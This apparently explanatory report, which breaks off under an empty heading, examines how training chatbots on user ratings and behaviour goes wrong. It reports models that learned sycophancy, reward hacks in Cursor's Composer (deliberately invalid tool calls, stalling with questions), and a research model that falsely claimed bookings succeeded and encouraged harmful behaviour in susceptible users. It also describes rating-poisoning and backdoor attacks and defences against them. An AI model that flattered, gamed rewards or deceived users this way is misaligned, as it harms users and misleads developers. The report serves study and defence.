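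A project can publish its rules and still keep some of its tests secret. *Humanity's Last Exam* held back a second set of questions for later use. OpenAssistant's published settings don't include control questions, but the project could have used some and kept them secret until the volunteers had finished.

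## Likes, ratings and user behaviour as training signals in commercial products

OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were training a chatbot and had guidelines to follow, whereas people who press thumbs-up in a commercial chatbot are mostly reacting to an answer. Companies like this feedback partly because it is free and plentiful. But it can make a model worse even if nobody gives false ratings on purpose, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them and often can't tell whether an answer is right.

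### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

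OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

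OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the rewards, but a made-up example shows how adding a reward for users' approval can favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer does, 1.14 to 1.10. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because it would only measure users' approval more precisely.

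Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The automated tests mostly looked good and users liked the model, but some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked with a team from *The New York Times* to interview more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released the update without testing for sycophancy, which was not part of its launch process.

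The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well. The expert testers instead compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restored version dated from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science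 and coding.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The employees said OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but its longer account, published days later, lists user feedback as one of several possible causes. Training the same model without the new reward would help settle the question, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

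### Meta's Love reactions

Meta did publish such a comparison, for its chatbot Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-ups because hearts better predicted whether a new user would stay. When the share of replies that a user gave a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The equivalent figure for thumbs-ups was 5%. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using Meta AI.

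The system works like this:

1. Meta collects a million replies from real conversations, of which 100,000 have a heart. Only about 0.1% of all replies get one, so a random million would have contained about 1,000.
2. It trains a reward model to predict the probability of a heart from the conversation and the reply. Every reply without a heart counts as a negative example, although most satisfied users press nothing, just as most of BlenderBot 3's users never flagged a bad reply.
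3. It combines this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that it trained on annotators' judgments. Each has its own set of prompts.
4. The chatbot writes four answers to a prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one.

The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The researchers then tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

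| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The first figure is quite uncertain, because its margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues summarise the results as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That summary is generous, because under the usual formula for reward models, a 0.25-point fall in helpfulness means annotators would prefer the new version's answer only about 44% of the time.

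The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with users returning, but people also often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The heavily weighted version overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations that had barely begun. When one user said hello, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting, and when another typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

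The Love reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because few users send a heart after a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried removing such examples from the training data, but this barely helped, so they kept them and relied on the safety reward to counteract their effect.

The reward model already predicted Love reactions well, so a more accurate one would not have solved the main problem. When Meta tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

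One suggestion is to count the Love reward only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. If the two scores are combined in a weighted sum, a warm enough reply can score well even when it is unhelpful. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this and still allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the conversation is really over.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Programmers can judge code by running it, which should make their reactions more informative than hearts. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its model Composer on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

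1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' interactions with the current version, and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It tests the new version for signs that it has got worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

The speed matters because once the model has changed, reactions to an older version may keep pushing it further in a direction that no longer helps. The method also needs a great deal of computing power. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), which covered Cursor's account in March, mentions thousands of graphics processors.

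In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable these gains are.

Cursor also reports two reward hacks. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, it did better by making an invalid call and avoiding the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

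The other hack was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many. The rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

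Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it. Each hack therefore becomes "a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users may well have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. It found the excessive questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, which developers can also do in simulations. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor used automated monitoring to find reward hacking in the artificial tasks it trained a later model on.

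The argument also depends on users noticing bad work soon enough. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is enough time to see a program crash, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Until someone finds it, the edit counts as one the user chose to keep.

### Thanks for a failed task

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't check the result. Small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, while another AI model played the customers. Each agent handled 30 conversations a day and trained each night on the ones that seemed to have gone well. A separate model chose these by reading the customer's reaction, without seeing what the agent had done.

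The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. One wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed, but the customer replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide" ("That's perfect. Thank you for your help"). The model that rated customers' reactions gave this reply the top score, and the failed conversation was used for training. The model classified the customers' reactions correctly, since they were sincerely grateful, but about 80% of the conversations used to train both the larger and smaller agents were failures. Only 47 of 232 had succeeded for the larger agents, and 42 of 212 for the smaller ones.

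After 30 days the larger agents completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. On airline tasks they fell from 25% to 2%. Kongsilp also trained agents only on conversations that a database check had confirmed as successful. These agents improved on airline tasks, from 28% to 35%, but their overall score fell from 23% to 13%, perhaps because most of the successful conversations were about airlines. There were only three agents of each kind, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, but the difference on airline tasks is much clearer. The smaller agents that learned from customers' reactions declined less, probably because they accepted only about two conversations a day.

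Politeness can mislead a model even when users do know the result. In another experiment, agents bought things in a simulated online shop for customers who could tell whether a purchase was right. One customer got nothing and left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" An earlier version of the judging model scored this as a complete success. After learning from one to three such goodbyes on the first night, three of the five agents that relied on that version almost stopped buying anything.

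Kongsilp then made the judging model first check whether the customer had given a clear verdict. This cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it misclassified as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five agents did nearly as well as agents trained on verified successes, though the fifth failed after learning from a single polite goodbye. The stricter check also left the agents with only about two conversations a day to learn from. By day 60, the four agents that had done well had lost most of their gains, for reasons that remain unclear.

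These experiments don't refute Cursor's argument. Kongsilp's models were very small and learned from what simulated users said, whereas Cursor bases its rewards partly on whether real programmers keep the code, and tests each new version before releasing it. Kongsilp also recommends learning from what people do, because politeness may lead them to thank an agent but won't lead them to buy something. But users can only act on what they know. A programmer who keeps a faulty edit because it seems to work is mistaken in the same way as the customer who believes the flights are cancelled.

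This may matter more as coding models take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to come back every few hours or less often, and to give clearer feedback because they will be judging a finished result. They will also have more code to check, and some will probably accept it without reading much of it.

### Manipulating the users who allow it

An earlier experiment suggested that training on user feedback could lead to manipulation and deception, which are worse than flattery or laziness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Over several rounds, they had it talk to simulated users, then used KTO to train it on those users' positive and negative ratings.

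In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting susceptible. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It can treat them differently because it sees background information about each user. Honest ratings from the other 98% mainly affect how it treats users with similar backgrounds, and do little to correct how it treats users with different ones.

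Average ratings would not reveal the problem. If harmful encouragement raised approval among 2% of users from 50% to 90% and changed nothing for everyone else, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

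Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned a tactic less likely to look like misconduct to a filter or a user. It talked users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

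The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and in the main experiments the background information included hints about which users were gullible. They report that the targeting also occurred without such hints. Real users would send weaker and more varied signals, but a company would collect far more of them.

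Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Their report does not show that ChatGPT learned to target these people, or that training on ratings caused the crises. But harm to a few people among hundreds of millions would hardly affect an average satisfaction score.

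### How companies use feedback now

OpenAI kept using ratings after the GPT-4o episode. In its 2025 statements, it still called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each launch, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B test results are good.

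It is easier to measure whether people come back than whether they are satisfied in the long term, but users of the sycophantic version also came back more often. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company tracks whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

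Meta has described a more cautious use of user reactions to train its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the main reward signal from trained annotators because signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select answers for the model to imitate. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

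This should prevent accidents like the constant goodbyes, but training still rewards the characters for pleasing users. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta judged each new version by how much people used it. The best result was a 19.4% increase in one measure of engagement. Each test lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people became dependent on the characters or tired of them.

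Researchers are also trying to train models on users' follow-up messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University found that 26.5% of users' messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. They had a model use the feedback in each request to rewrite its answer, then trained it to prefer the new version. They filtered out rewrites that scored worse than the original and describe such filtering as essential.

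*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies to its answers, without ratings or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that they wanted only yes or no. The method recalculates how likely each word of the answer would have been if the model had seen this complaint first. The extra words become less likely, and training moves the model towards these new probabilities. After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five measures the researchers used, although one with 4 billion got worse at difficult maths and coding questions.

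A complaint contains more information than the absence of a heart reaction, but it can be mistaken. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, training on the complaint could make the model less likely to give that answer, which would be another way for it to learn sycophancy.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, whereas Meta's Love system predicted a single reaction. Developers could then see which behaviour a model was exploiting and penalise it.

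Replacing users with automated judges doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that training can amplify sycophancy when a judge's written criteria treat supportiveness as agreeing with people or avoiding conflict. Developers who write such criteria build the users' bias into the judge's instructions.

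## Experiments on poisoning a model through user feedback

Users who thank a chatbot for a failed booking are usually sincere, but a hostile user could try to plant a falsehood by giving the model a thumbs-up whenever it gets a particular fact wrong. This seems unlikely to work, because one person's ratings are a tiny share of those a large company collects, and because users can rate a model's answers but can't write them.

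*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, tested poisoning through user feedback on small models with simulated users. A few hundred dishonest ratings made a model much more likely to pick a false statement over a true one and led it to write insecure code. The ratings did not make the model state invented facts in its own words.

### How a rating can plant a false answer

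Ordinary users control two things, their request and their rating. The attack uses both:

1. The attacker writes requests to which the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one.
2. Whenever the false answer appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up.
3. The company later trains the model on everyone's feedback, including the attacker's.

The attacker needs both answers to appear. If the model never gave the false one, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it gave the false one every time, training could hardly make that answer more likely.

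The company serves the retrained model to everybody, so any change can affect other users. But they won't phrase their questions as the attacker did, so the attack depends on the model applying what it learned from the attacker's requests to similar ones. Ordinary feedback depends on this too, since a thumbs-up for one clear explanation of fractions is meant to improve other explanations.

The false answers are easy to get. Hillel and colleagues got them in about 47% of attempts with Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% with Zephyr-7B-beta and 43% with GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model. At 43%, collecting 200 false answers takes about 465 requests, or just under eight hours at one request a minute.

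### What 200 bad ratings did

The main experiments used KTO, the method that learns from ratings of single answers, to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The training set usually had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of preference data. A program assigned the attacker's ratings, and no real users took part.

OpenAI limited the InstructGPT data to 200 prompts per user ID, and a similar cap on ratings would not have stopped this attacker. But 200 ratings make up 10% of the feedback only in a very small system. BlenderBot 3's users gave 155,000 pieces of feedback, and 10% of that is 15,500.

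The researchers tried to plant a claim that an invented animal, the wag, lives in the African jungle. They also tried to plant false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the American stock market in one day, and code that skips the usual check that a website is genuine, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data.

| Target | False or insecure option chosen in a two-option test | Appeared in open answers |
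|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The figure for the animal was 51% when the attacker used only the contrived requests and 65% when those requests also contained the plain question that other people would ask.

A model that picked at random would choose the false option half the time, so at 51% Zephyr had stopped favouring the true statement, and at 65% it leaned towards the false one. Its starting rate of 34% on financial news shows that it was already unreliable on those questions.

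Zephyr's score on a short general knowledge test barely changed after the attack involving the animal, so a developer who ran only tests of that kind after training would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

When the researchers asked the model an open-ended question about what a wag is, it kept giving its original kind of answer. The result was the same for the animals and the financial news, with training sets of up to 5,000 examples and poisoned shares of up to 40%. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers, but half of the examples were poisoned, a larger share of a company's feedback than any ordinary user supplies.

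Preference training can teach a model a false claim that it then repeats in its own words. When the researchers put plain questions with false answers directly into the training set, as an insider could, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. An ordinary user can get the model to produce the false answers only through contrived requests, so the model probably learns to give them mainly in response to such requests. A test that asks the model to choose between two statements may detect a much weaker effect.

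The two kinds of test also used differently trained models. For the open questions, the researchers made smaller adjustments over three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO otherwise risked ruining the model. This may explain some of the difference between the table's columns. The scoring is less of a worry, because people reviewed a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on the open answers and agreed with all of them in the final check.

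Hillel and colleagues think that the attack on code worked better because the model could already write code both ways. Training only had to make one way more likely, whereas the other attacks had to replace what the model had learned with something new. If so, coding tools are a more realistic target than encyclopedic facts.

### The weaker effect with DPO

The researchers repeated the experiment on invented animals with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They report figures of 11% for choosing the false option and 5% for making the false claim in open answers. It is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either would be far below the 51–65% they got with KTO. They nevertheless call the effects comparable and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method, but their results show only that DPO doesn't prevent the attack.

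Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also got limited results with DPO in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, even though their attacker could supply both answers in each pair. In 10% of the pairs, the preferred answer expressed a negative opinion of AI that the user hadn't asked for. After training, a model with 2.8 billion parameters volunteered such opinions in 30% of its answers to new questions about AI, and a model with 7 billion parameters did so in 7%. Before training, the rate was 1% for both.

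Yet the models had learned to give the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this didn't carry over to the models' output because DPO rewards the gap between the two answers' probabilities rather than the probability of the preferred answer. Suppose a hostile answer has a probability of 0.01% and a neutral one 0.1%. DPO can reverse their order by cutting the neutral answer's probability to 0.001%, but the hostile answer will still almost never appear.

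KTO works more directly than DPO on the probability of the rewarded answer, which may be why it helped the attacker more in the MIT experiments. But this doesn't explain why DPO had so little effect on the choice test there, where the model also only had to compare two answers.

Other attacks on DPO have worked much better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports 86% success in one attack on a model that handles images and text, with 5% of the pairs poisoned. That attacker crafted the pairs, which chatbot users can't do.

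### Number or share?

Having millions of users helps protect a company from an attack by any one of them only if the attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are bad, rather than the number.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters most. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

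The best-known evidence for this view comes from a different stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

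They found similar results when they trained existing models further on examples of good answers. In one experiment, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a trigger phrase switch GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. By their estimate, the number needed at this stage grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. With natural logarithms, that means a dataset of 100,000 examples needs about a quarter more poisoned examples than one of 1,000.

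The number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues made each adjustment to GPT-3.5 Turbo smaller, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. They did not test preference training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

Training on clean data afterwards also weakened the backdoors. In one test, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But later training may not always remove a backdoor. In a single training run described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted through 0.1% of the original training text still worked after DPO. Its success rate was 24%, counting a case as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

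Clean data probably dilute the poison only if they cover the same phrase or topic. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so training on more of it doesn't teach the model how to respond to that phrase. Likewise, honest users don't rate answers about an animal that somebody has just invented. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that ordinary feedback can't cancel the attacker's feedback because it mostly pulls the model in unrelated directions.

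In a simplified reward model that scores the answers to each question separately, the effect of false votes depends on their share of the votes on that question, not on the total amount of feedback. If 100 votes favour the false answer to a question and nobody else votes on it, the reward model learns that people prefer the false answer, even if it also receives 10,000 votes on other questions. If 300 honest users vote on the same two answers, the predicted preference for the false one falls to 100 / 400, or 25%.

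In real models, feedback on one question has some effect on the answers to others. But an attacker should still find it easier to corrupt a model's answers about a small company than about a famous one, because few honest users ask about the small company, and those who do may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

### What the other evidence adds

For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO. In one set of attacks, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention a name such as Tesla or Trump. The increase in mentions, averaged over four such targets, ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82, depending on the model. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

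The effect grew quickly with the share of poisoned data. According to the formula that Fu and colleagues fitted for one 8-billion-parameter model, the model would mention Tesla in about 0.25% of answers with 1% of the data poisoned, and in about 4.5% with 3% poisoned. But the clean dataset stayed the same, so the number of poisoned pairs tripled too, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered.

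Some poisoned examples are far more effective than others, so their number and share aren't enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes backdoor experiments in which success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were selected, even though the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In the earlier preference-poisoning experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues, the attacker needed to flip only 0.3% of the comparisons because they were carefully chosen. An ordinary user can't see the training data or run test attacks on a company's model, so their results would depend much more on luck.

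Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many preference pairs an attacker must add to give a simplified model a chosen behaviour. They prove that a certain number is enough, and that this number grows in proportion to the honest data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe it as the number an attacker needs. But the proof doesn't rule out a cleverer attack that needs fewer, so it doesn't establish that an attacker's success depends on the share of poisoned data.

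Nika and colleagues also calculate a minimum attack size for DPO, below which no attack can succeed. With enough honest data, this minimum falls below zero and so rules out no attack. Their attacker also wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, which should be much harder than planting one claim. They find that the further the attacker's target is from the original model, the better DPO resists the attack compared with training through a reward model.

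Yang, Xu and Lai calculate a minimum number of votes that an attacker must flip if they change existing votes instead of adding new ones. In their simplified version of DPO, flipping one vote changes the total training signal by at most 2β, where β is a number the developer sets. If the honest votes and the training penalties pull the model away from the attacker's target with combined strength G, the attacker must flip at least G/(2β) votes. With β at 0.1 and G at 20, the attacker must flip at least 100.

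Honest votes unrelated to the attacker's target add nothing to G. So the formula is consistent with the example of the 300 honest users, whose votes mattered because they were about the same question.

### Training that tolerates false votes

Methods designed to handle careless annotators don't necessarily stop an attacker. Fu and colleagues tried rDPO, a version of DPO that allows for noisy votes, but it lowered the average damage from an attack only slightly, from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another method, IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, lowered it to 22.7.

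In October 2026 Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence against deliberate flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The developer first sets K, the largest number of flipped votes to plan for. Training then works like this:

1. Score each pair of answers by how much a flipped vote on it could affect training. The score depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one won, so flipping the vote doesn't change it.
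2. Remove the K pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.
3. Train the model with DPO on the rest.

This removes the pairs on which a false vote could do the most harm, along with any honest votes on them. It doesn't identify which votes are false, and it leaves false votes on other pairs in place. The researchers prove that if the attacker flips at most K votes, the trained model stays within a certain distance of the model that ordinary DPO would have produced from honest data. This limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that the attack fails.

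The limit can also be very loose. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs and K is 200, the 200 highest scores are all 0.2, and the next highest is 0.1. The worst possible shifts in the average training signal are then:

- With no defence, 200 flips can shift it by 200 × 0.2 / 2,000 = 0.02.
- After trimming, 200 flips among the remaining pairs can shift it by 200 × 0.1 / 1,800 = 0.011.
- Trimming also distorts training by discarding honest votes. The researchers' formula allows for a shift of up to (200 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.2) / 2,000 = 0.03.

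The guaranteed limit with the defence is therefore 0.041, about twice the limit without it. The limit is also higher with the defence for other scores, because the allowance for discarded votes alone is at least as large as the limit for undefended DPO. The defence can still help in practice, since discarding pairs may do much less harm than the formula allows for. In the experiments, removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-scoring ones.

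The proof of the guarantee covers a simplified model that only reweights a fixed set of features, whereas a real language model also changes its features as it learns. The proof also assumes that training stays reasonably close to the starting point and that K is large enough, but someone with many accounts can exceed K. A higher K gives more protection but discards more good data when there is no attack. The method applies to votes between two answers, while Hillel and colleagues got their strongest results with ratings of single answers.

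*TPO* (2026) tests another robust training method with 10% to 40% of the votes flipped. Such shares are plausible for a small dataset from an untrustworthy supplier, but a single user of a popular chatbot would flip a far smaller share.

Developers can also act before training, by limiting how much each account contributes or by filtering users, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3. Hundreds of contrived requests about one obscure subject should be easy to notice, unless the attacker varies them and spreads them over many accounts. Developers can also avoid using public ratings for questions of fact, which fits Meta's conclusion that Love reactions were probably useful only for tone and style.

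### From the laboratory to a real product

These experiments don't show that anyone has poisoned a deployed chatbot through its feedback buttons. Hillel and colleagues used models that anyone can download, and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They also contacted the major AI companies about the weakness. Souly and colleagues poisoned only their own customised versions of a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tay's users attacked a public product, but by talking to it, not by rating its answers.

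A company may also process feedback differently from the MIT experiment, which trained the model directly on the attacker's ratings. If the company combined users' ratings with other rewards, as Meta did with Love reactions, a false answer would need a high combined score to be reinforced. But a helpfulness reward might not penalise a plausible falsehood on a subject the annotators knew nothing about.

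If a real attack succeeded, outsiders could easily mistake the result for an ordinary error, since chatbots invent facts and write insecure code even when no one has attacked them. To tell the difference, the company would have to find the ratings that rewarded the error, check whether they came from a few related accounts, and retrain the model without them to see whether the error went away.

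## Chatbot Arena: public votes that rank AI models

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public leaderboard that AI companies cite when they launch a model, so people have a commercial reason to cheat. In simulations, researchers have moved models up the leaderboard with false votes, but nobody has shown that this has happened on the real site. The best-documented dispute is instead about developers who test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

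### How votes become scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models. They can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it discards conversations that mention a model's name or its maker.

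The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies reward models. On the leaderboard's scale, which Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, write out, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the exponent is −100 / 400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.562, A's chance of winning is 1 / 1.562, or 64%. A 10-point lead gives only a 51.4% chance, and distinguishing that reliably from an even contest would take about 4,600 votes between the two models.

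The site finds the scores that best fit the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Every score depends on the others. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair, but a false vote about two models can also affect a third model's score.

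### Why developers train on the votes

The site publishes some of its conversations and votes for researchers, and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. In January 2026 the company that now runs the site, then called LMArena, said that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026). A false vote could therefore affect a model's training as well as its rank.

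Training on the site's data can help a model do well on similar questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of this data in a model's training set from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site, now called Arena, objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. This is a fair reason to question the size of the effect. But the model also did slightly worse on a test unrelated to the site, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, which suggests that it had learned to do well on this kind of test more than to give better answers in general.

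### How good the votes are

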